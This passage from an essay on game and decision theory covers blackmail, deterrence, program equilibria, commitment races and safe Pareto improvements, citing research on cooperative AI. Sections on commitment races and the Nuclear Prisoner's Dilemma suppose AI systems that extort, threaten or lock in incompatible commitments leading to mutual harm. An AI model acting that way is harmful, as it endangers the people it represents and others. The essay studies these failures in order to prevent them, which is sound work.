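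The same calculation applies to a single blackmailer who predicts correctly with probability *q* and attacks only when he expects to be paid. A payer loses 100*q* million on average and a refuser loses 150(1 − *q*) million, so refusing is the better policy when *q* is above 60 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy, refusers lose an average of 15 million and payers lose 90 million. But one refuser in ten still gets the virus, and refusing then costs it 50 million more than paying would. If we extend Gauthier's later test for failed threats to dispositions, it implies that this agent should give in.

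If the blackmailer doesn't predict at all, *s* is zero and a refuser loses an extra 50 million every time, so policy-level theories don't recommend refusing. A commenter on the essay about the ultimatum game gives a similar example, a "5%-Bot" that always offers 5 per cent. Even an updateless responder should accept, because no policy of hers would change the offer.

The agent might also give in some of the time, as Yudkowsky's responder does. The blackmailer gains 100 million if the agent pays and loses 150 million if it refuses, so he loses money on average whenever the chance of payment is below 60 per cent. An agent that paid with a probability just under 60 per cent would still give him no reason to attack. If he attacked anyway, the agent would lose about 120 million on average instead of 150 million. But the agent can use this policy only if it knows how much the blackmailer stands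 to gain and lose.

### Threats and deterrents

Policy-level theorists recommend refusing blackmail, but they also recommend that the incumbent threaten to fight when entrants can read its policy. An entrant could treat that threat as blackmail and enter anyway. If the incumbent foresaw this, it would do better to accommodate.

To be consistent, a policy-level agent needs some way to tell a threat it should ignore from a deterrent it should respect. It could first ask whether the other party would want to follow through anyway. A bank that repossesses a house after the owner stops paying gets something it can sell, so the owner should take its warnings seriously. The researcher, by contrast, loses 150 million if the virus goes off. This test identifies ordinary warnings, but it treats most deterrents as threats. A price war hurts the incumbent, and rejecting $3 costs the responder $3. Even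 the trading agent's refusal costs it more than paying, and its readiness to refuse is meant to influence the researcher.

Another approach is to compare each threat with what would have happened if the other party had stayed away. The researcher's virus would leave the agent worse off than if he had never appeared, whereas the agent's refusal only prevents him from profiting from his attack. This comes closer to what people usually mean by the distinction, but it often depends on who is entitled to what. Suppose a robber says he will burn down a warehouse unless the owner pays him, and the owner says she will burn it down before she lets him have the goods. Both threaten the same fire, but we call hers a deterrent because she owns the warehouse. We can't tell from payoffs alone who owns a warehouse, or whether an incumbent has any right to keep a market to itself. In the ultimatum game,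 a responder who rejects $3 is defending her share if $5 is fair, but trying to extort more than her share if $3 is fair.

Yudkowsky's examples suggest that an agent should ask whether a demand exists because agents of its kind give in, a test that doesn't require a theory of ownership. Nobody should refuse the harvest from a field that yields "unfairly" little grain, since refusing won't make the field yield more. A robot that rejects every offer below $9 is different if someone designed it that way, because giving in rewards people for building such robots. Yudkowsky would offer it $9 at most 55 per cent of the time, which keeps its average payoff just below $5.

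This test fits the policy rule well, since it measures how much the agent's policy affects what other people do. But the agent may be unable to tell why a robot behaves as it does. The builder has an incentive to make the robot look like a natural obstacle, or to send an employee who has no authority to negotiate.

Also, both sides can apply the test. The agent is disposed to refuse because refusal makes blackmailers back down, so a blackmailer who applied the test would ignore that disposition and release the virus anyway. If neither gives way, each loses at least $150 million.

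## When every player can commit

The blackmailer and the trading agent ruin each other when each settles on a policy that ignores the other's. Game theorists study this kind of clash with program games, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before it moves. Every policy is then visible to the other players and binding on the player who submitted it.

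### Programs that read each other

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2, whichever fund spends it, and a dollar it spends on cleaning up its own town at 3. Neither cares about the other's town. The table gives payoffs in units of 10,000, with Fund 1's first.

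| | Fund 2: climate | Fund 2: own town |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund 1: climate** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| **Fund 1: own town** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in the only equilibrium each fund gives to its own town and gets 3 when it could have had 4.

Now suppose each fund submits a program that compares the other program's text with its own. The program gives to the climate if the texts are identical and to its own town otherwise. When both funds submit this program, the texts match and each fund gets 4. A fund that submits anything else gets at most 3, because the other program then gives to its own town. Neither fund can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium of the program game.

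Economists knew of this program in the 1980s. The idea behind it is that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz (2004) turned this idea into a general theorem in *Program equilibrium*. Fortnow (2008) explains in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* that Tennenholtz's programs contained no loops, so they always finished running.

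The theorem uses a player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold the player to if the player makes the best reply to their strategies:

min over *s₋ᵢ* of max over *aᵢ* of *uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ)*.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states that a combination of payoffs is possible in an equilibrium of the program game exactly when the players can produce it by choosing their strategies independently and it gives each player at least their minimax payoff.

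Such payoffs are possible because the players can all submit the same text, which lists each player's part in the plan and a punishment for each player. If all the texts match, the programs carry out the plan. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to the minimax payoff, so the player gains nothing by changing it. Results like this are called folk theorems. They are best known from repeated games, where players punish a defection in later rounds, but here the players meet only once.

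### Good and bad equilibria

The theorem allows outcomes that backward induction excludes. The farmer who wants help with his harvest can submit a program that repays the help, and his neighbour can submit one that helps only if the farmer's program has the expected form. Helping and repaying are then part of an equilibrium, although they are not even a Nash equilibrium in the original game.

But the theorem also allows many bad outcomes. Suppose Fund 1 gives to the climate with probability *a* and Fund 2 does so with probability *b*. Fund 1 gets 3 − *a* + 2*b* and Fund 2 gets 3 − *b* + 2*a*. Each fund's minimax payoff is 3, so it is still an equilibrium for both funds to give to their own towns. Another equilibrium is for Fund 1 to always give to the climate and Fund 2 to do so half the time. Fund 2 then gets 4.5, while Fund 1 gets 3, the same as if both had given to their own towns.

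In the entry game, the minimax payoffs are 0 for the entrant and 1 for the incumbent. The entrant can therefore stay out in equilibrium, for payoffs of 0 and 2, or enter and be accommodated, for payoffs of 1 each. In another equilibrium, the entrant enters half the time and the incumbent responds to half of those entries with a price war. The entrant averages 0 and the incumbent 1.25, so the incumbent would do better, and the entrant no worse, if the entrant always stayed out.

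Subgame perfection can't help choose among these equilibria. Once the players have submitted their programs, nobody has a decision left to make, so the only subgame is the whole game.

Even more outcomes can be equilibria if players submit rules about actions instead of programs. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, consider rules such as "I go on holiday if you go". Such rules may conflict, for instance if one person will go only with the other, who will go only alone. Bastianello and Ismail assume that everyone then gets the worst payoff in the game. With two players, they prove a folk theorem much like Tennenholtz's. With four or more, every outcome can be an equilibrium, because the players can choose rules that no single person can change without causing a conflict.

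### Cooperation for causal reasons

Cooperation in a program game doesn't require a policy-level decision theory. Anthony DiGiovanni, who researches conflict between AI systems, makes this point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). A fund's choice of program affects what the other program does, because the other program reads it. A causal decision theorist who expects the other fund to submit the program that tests for a copy will therefore submit that program too. She would give to her own town only if she had to choose an action directly, with no program for the other side to read.

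This makes the program a commitment device, like the incumbent's contract to fight. The theorem shows what players can achieve when they are bound, not that an unbound farmer should return his neighbour's help. DiGiovanni also doubts that policy-level agents gain much in practice from not having to commit beforehand, since a causal theorist can commit in advance to a general policy.

### Programs that run each other

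Programs that test for a copy are fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. The two charities' programs would probably differ too, because each would contain code about its own charity's causes.

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but if both programs begin this way, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, such as 1 per cent. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without running a simulation. Each program further up the chain then copies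 that move, so both players cooperate.

To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose a fund submits a different program, which gives to the climate with probability *b*. Oesterheld's program then gives to the climate with probability ε + (1 − ε)*b*, and the fund's payoff is

3 − *b* + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*b*] = 3 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*b*.

This rises with *b* as long as ε is below one half, so the fund does best by cooperating every time, which earns it 4. The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

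Another kind of program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. But proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible in practice, while running one is easy. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that simulation-based and proof-based programs also cooperate with each other, so the players don't have to agree on a method.

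Simulation is harder with three players. A program that simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. Each of these does the same, so the number nearly doubles at every level. Simulating only one player, chosen at random, doesn't always work either. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 has to help punish whichever of players 2 and 3 defects first. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

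Cooper and colleagues' programs avoid this by reading a shared list of random numbers, which determines how many imaginary earlier rounds there have been. They simulate every player in every earlier round and respond to the whole history. The simulations always end because each one starts from an earlier round than the program running it. Such programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax value. Cooper and colleagues also prove that programs relying on simulation can't achieve all the payoffs Tennenholtz's theorem allows if they don't have a shared list.

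A player's program can also control what private information the player reveals. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, imagine a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. The country could safely admit inspectors if its program revealed the information only to a country whose own program was committed to the peaceful plan. DiGiovanni and Clifton use this kind of conditional disclosure to prove a folk theorem for games with private information.

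### When reading a policy costs money

Program games assume that everyone can read everyone else's program for free. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In their example, Alice can entrust her savings of $100,000 to an AI sold by a company called Bobble. If Bobble has told the AI to cooperate, each side gains $25,000. If not, Bobble takes everything, and Alice loses $100,000 while Bobble gains $150,000. Alice can also walk away, and then neither side gains anything.

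Without simulation, Alice walks away. If she can find out what the system will do for $7,000, there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble cooperates 93 per cent of the time. Alice simulates the system with probability 5/6 and trusts it blindly otherwise. Both choices are worth $16,250 to her:

- **Trust blindly:** 0.93 × 25,000 − 0.07 × 100,000 = 16,250.
- **Simulate first:** 0.93 × 25,000 − 7,000 = 16,250.

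Bobble is also indifferent, since cheating gets it $150,000 one time in six, or $25,000 on average. If simulating cost only $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1 per cent of the time, but Alice would still simulate with probability 5/6, because that probability keeps Bobble indifferent. The old equilibrium, in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away, remains possible.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players in a broad class of games where the only obstacle is a lack of trust. In other games it can help only one of them, or harm both. In the entry game, being able to read the incumbent's policy can hurt the entrant. An entrant that can't read the policy enters and gets 1. If it can read the policy for free and always makes its best reply, the incumbent adopts a policy of fighting and the entrant gets 0.

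### Commitments made in turn

In a program game, the players submit their programs at the same time. Landis and Schwartzbach instead let players make what they call absolute commitments, one after another, where each commitment can depend on the contents of later ones. Suppose a new British prime minister learns that an enemy has already ordered its submarines to attack if the letters of last resort call for retaliation. The enemy has gained an advantage by committing first, because an order to retaliate would now cause an attack instead of deterring one.

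The order of commitment also matters in the entry game. If the incumbent commits first, it promises to fight every entrant, even one that has bound itself to enter. The entrant's best reply is to stay out, and the incumbent gets 2. If the entrant commits first, it binds itself to enter whatever the incumbent does. The incumbent then accommodates, and each gets 1.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if adding such commitments, in any order, leaves the subgame-perfect payoffs unchanged. They apply this test to two published systems for holding a buyer's payment until a trade is complete, and find that only one is resilient. In the other, the seller can commit to a strategy that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that did arrive, and so lose a deposit. The risk is practical because players can use smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain,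 to make public and irrevocable commitments.

### Perfect prediction without commitment

In Ghislain Fourny, Stéphane Reiche and Jean-Pierre Dupuy's theory of perfect prediction equilibrium, no player commits to anything. The theory assumes that every player has correctly predicted how the game will end, and would have reacted to a different prediction. It rules out any ending that a player, having predicted it, would have acted to avoid.

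In the harvest case, suppose the neighbour predicts that he will help and get nothing in return. He would get 0 by helping, so he would stay at home for 9 instead, and the prediction would be false. The only other outcome of helping is that the farmer helps him in return. The neighbour then gets 10 instead of 9, so he helps, and the farmer repays him.

The same reasoning doesn't support the incumbent's threat. An entrant that predicted a price war would stay out, so a price war can't be the correct prediction. Accommodation is then the only possible response to entry, so the entrant enters the market. Gauthier's 1994 test also supports the promise but not the threat.

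Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy prove that every finite game without hidden moves or ties has exactly one such equilibrium, and that no other ending is better for everyone. Their theory therefore avoids the many equilibria of program games. Its weakness is the assumption that a player's choice would have been predicted correctly whatever he did. A farmer who has already received help can still keep his afternoon free, and Dekel and Gul would object to assuming that this too would have been predicted.

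The table compares what these approaches imply for the two games, leaving out randomised policies.

| Assumption | Entry game | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Backward induction, no commitments** | Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | No help |
| **Programs that read each other** | Entrant stays out, or enters and is accommodated | Help and repayment, or no help |
| **First mover reads the other's policy for free** | Entrant stays out | Help and repayment |
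| **Commitments made in turn** | Whoever commits first gets its preferred result | Help and repayment, in either order |
| **Perfect prediction** | Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | Help and repayment |

In the harvest case, both sides want the farmer to be bound, so it doesn't matter who commits first. In the entry game, each company wants a commitment that the other would like to prevent. DiGiovanni draws the same distinction between collective action problems, where everyone agrees on a better outcome and needs a way to reach it, and bargaining problems, where they disagree about which good outcome to aim for. Readable programs can solve collective action problems, but bargaining problems give each player a reason to commit before the others do.

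### The commitment race

Suppose each company in the entry game can commit before it learns what the other has done. The entrant can commit to entering whatever happens, and the incumbent can commit to fighting. A company that doesn't commit chooses its best reply later. Each payoff pair lists the entrant's payoff first.

| | Incumbent binds itself to fight | Incumbent keeps its options open |
|---|---|---|
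| **Entrant binds itself to enter** | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Entrant keeps its options open** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the incumbent and the entrant both commit, they end up in a price war that neither wanted, yet each may have good reason to commit. Let *e* be the probability the incumbent assigns to the entrant having already committed. Committing to fight is worth 2(1 − *e*) to the incumbent and waiting is worth 1, so the incumbent commits if *e* is below one half.

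Now suppose the entrant expects the incumbent to commit unless it sees in time that the entrant has already committed. If the entrant thinks the incumbent will see this in time with probability *t*, committing is worth *t* − (1 − *t*), or 2*t* − 1, and waiting is worth 0, so the entrant commits if *t* is above one half. If the incumbent thinks the entrant is probably still undecided, and the entrant thinks it will probably be seen in time, both will commit and the price war will follow.

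Daniel Kokotajlo generalises this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents who judge actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such agents are "bullies", because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats. When two of them meet, the one who commits first can largely control what the other does.

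Kokotajlo's "first" depends on what each agent knew about the other when it committed, not on clock time. An agent that predicts another's commitment and adapts to it has in effect moved second, even if the other agent hasn't acted yet. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a large number of commitments at once, so it doesn't take an agent out of the race.

Agents would make better commitments if they thought longer, but they risk learning about someone else's commitment while they think. Kokotajlo worries that this will push them to commit too early. In his example, two AI systems resolve to punish bullying and later discover that they define it differently. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives as bullying, where that solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the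 same fraction of the most they could have gained.

Suppose two people are dividing $200, but the second can't receive more than $100. The Nash solution gives them $100 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about $133 and the second about $67, two thirds of the most each could receive. If the first insists on $133 and the second on $100, their demands total $233. Each sees the other as a bully, although both demands are fair under a respectable theory.

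Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would see such a disaster coming. He answers that they have an incentive to commit before they have thought enough to see it. He also considers the objection that people rarely fight over threats today. He replies that a program can bind itself far more easily than a person can, and that people do fight when no authority restrains them. He isn't certain that the problem is serious.

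### Whether a good policy avoids the race

Yudkowsky thinks that a well-chosen policy would avoid the race, because it would already specify how to respond to other people's commitments. An updateless agent therefore need not fear information or hurry to commit. For example, the entrant's policy could be to enter if the incumbent has bound itself in order to deter entry. An incumbent that foresees this gains nothing by binding itself, however early.

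This reply works if the incumbent does foresee it. Martín Soto answers that updatelessness does not solve such problems, because the best policy depends on the agent's initial beliefs. Acting on what it learns about others helps an agent in some encounters and lets others exploit it in others, and no rule can weigh these possibilities without assigning them probabilities. In the entry game, those probabilities are *e* and *t*, and two updateless companies can start with different values for them and both commit.

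Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would be enough. A better Go player can beat a human more easily, but not a copy of itself. Similarly, agents that become better at coordinating may also become better at getting a larger share for themselves.

DiGiovanni compares two updateless agents who refuse to respond to each other's demands with two drivers in a game of Chicken, who head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Each driver has a reason to go straight if they expect the other to swerve. Two agents that follow the same decision theory may still fail to coordinate, because they may model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. DiGiovanni expects most capable agents to make fair demands, which more agents will accept, but he doesn't think theory rules out exceptions.

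### The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

A related debate concerns an opponent who can't be influenced at all. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a question posted on LessWrong, quotes an argument by Yudkowsky about a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, Nuke, which gives both players −100 if either chooses it. An extorter could threaten to choose Nuke unless the other player cooperates, and then defect when she cooperates.

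Yudkowsky says a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock, meaning a player that never responds to anything. Nobody would threaten a rock, because a rock can't give in. An agent should therefore be able to respond to offers that benefit both sides, but not to threats.

The questioner imagines an extorter who chooses Nuke even against rocks, to show its other victims that turning into a rock won't protect them. The extorter is now a rock too, and the player facing it must surrender or be destroyed.

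As with blackmail, refusing is the better policy only if it deters enough extorters. Suppose the other payoffs are those of the two charities, so that surrendering gives her 2. Suppose also that a share *s* of extorters would cooperate if they expected her to refuse, which gives each side 4, and that the rest would make the threat regardless. Always refusing is then worth 4*s* − 100(1 − *s*) to her, which is more than 2 only if *s* is above about 98 per cent.

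But she doesn't have to refuse every time, only often enough to make extortion unprofitable, as with low offers in the ultimatum game. An extorter gets 5 if she surrenders, −100 if she refuses, and 4 from ordinary cooperation. Extortion is therefore worse for the extorter than cooperation if she refuses with a probability above 1/105, slightly less than 1 per cent. Against an extorter who makes the threat regardless, refusing this often lowers her payoff by only about 1 on average. The policy deters other extorters only if they know about it and care about their own losses.

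The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), whose title refers to artificial superintelligence, argues that real agents needn't hurry to commit, because they only have to settle their demands before they look at anyone else's, and they can limit the damage if the demands conflict. Suppose two agents each claim 51 per cent of a pie. Under the proposed rule, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. They end up with 47 per cent each, since 49 − 0.5 × (51 − 47) = 47. Without the second penalty, an agent could claim 70 per cent at no risk to itself, in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30.

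The essay's author later found a flaw in the argument. An agent could add an exception to its policy and give in to anyone who became a rock before learning about the exception. This would spare the agent some fights without encouraging anyone who knew about the exception to become a rock, but those who became rocks in ignorance would benefit. A reader replied that refusing punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, even though the rock can no longer respond. If many rocks are former bargainers in disguise, people will learn to suspect all of them. The author accepted that this might work, but only if the bargainer's decision depended in some way on how others would later treat rocks.

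### Safe Pareto improvements

Players can agree in advance to limit the harm from incompatible commitments instead of trying to prevent those commitments. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the players' strategies that, whatever the original strategies were, never leaves anyone worse off and sometimes leaves someone better off.

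*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. If both assistants choose slot 1, the first person gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both choose slot 2, the payoffs are 1 and 3, and if both choose slot 3, they are 1 and 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person may submit a program that always chooses their own favourite slot because they expect the other to yield, and then no meeting takes place.

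Each person can instead submit a program that can renegotiate. It works as follows:

1. The program checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If not, it follows its original instructions.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their original instructions.
3. If they would choose different slots and both programs accept slot 3 as the replacement, it chooses slot 3. Otherwise, it keeps to the original result.

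The two people who both insisted now get 1 each instead of 0. If one would have yielded, they still meet at the other's favourite time, so neither loses anything they could have won by bargaining.

The idea grew out of Caspar Oesterheld's unpublished work on "surrogate goals" in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Oesterheld and Conitzer later designed their theory for people who couldn't assign probabilities to how their representatives would play. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé extend it to players who have such probabilities and maximise expected utility. They show that each player will prefer some program that can renegotiate if the player is certain that nobody will punish it for this and chooses renegotiation when the expected payoffs are equal.

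Under similar assumptions, they also show that players will be willing to renegotiate until each gets at least the lowest payoff they would have in any efficient outcome. For the meeting, that is 1 each. Accepting this much is safe, because no efficient agreement would give either person less. The result doesn't guarantee an efficient outcome, since slot 1 would be better than slot 3 for one person and no worse for the other. But trying to guarantee more brings back the disagreement about who should get it.

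In the entry game, the lowest efficient payoffs are 0 for the entrant and 1 for the incumbent, which are also what each company gets when the other wins the commitment race. If the companies could renegotiate a price war to those payoffs, a clash would be no worse for either than losing the race.

However, this could also make them bolder. The incumbent would now expect 2(1 − *e*) + *e*, or 2 − *e*, from binding itself to fight. This is at least 1 whatever *e* is, so an incumbent that used to hold back for fear of a price war would no longer have reason to. An entrant that would have met a cautious incumbent and got 1 could now get 0. The improvement is therefore safe only if the players keep their original strategies.

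DiGiovanni raised a similar worry about an earlier proposal in which two sides make a series of concessions to avoid a fight. An agent that expects its opponent to back down may refuse to take part, because the opponent could make bolder demands once fighting was no longer a danger. The opponent could promise not to, but that promise is hard to check because it concerns what the opponent would have demanded without the procedure.

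DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) accordingly treats the adoption of safe Pareto improvements as an open problem. AI systems or the people directing them might lock in commitments that rule out these improvements, or give others a reason to reject them. DiGiovanni's *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes early plans for testing AI models for such behaviour. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals*, only the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers work on the problem.
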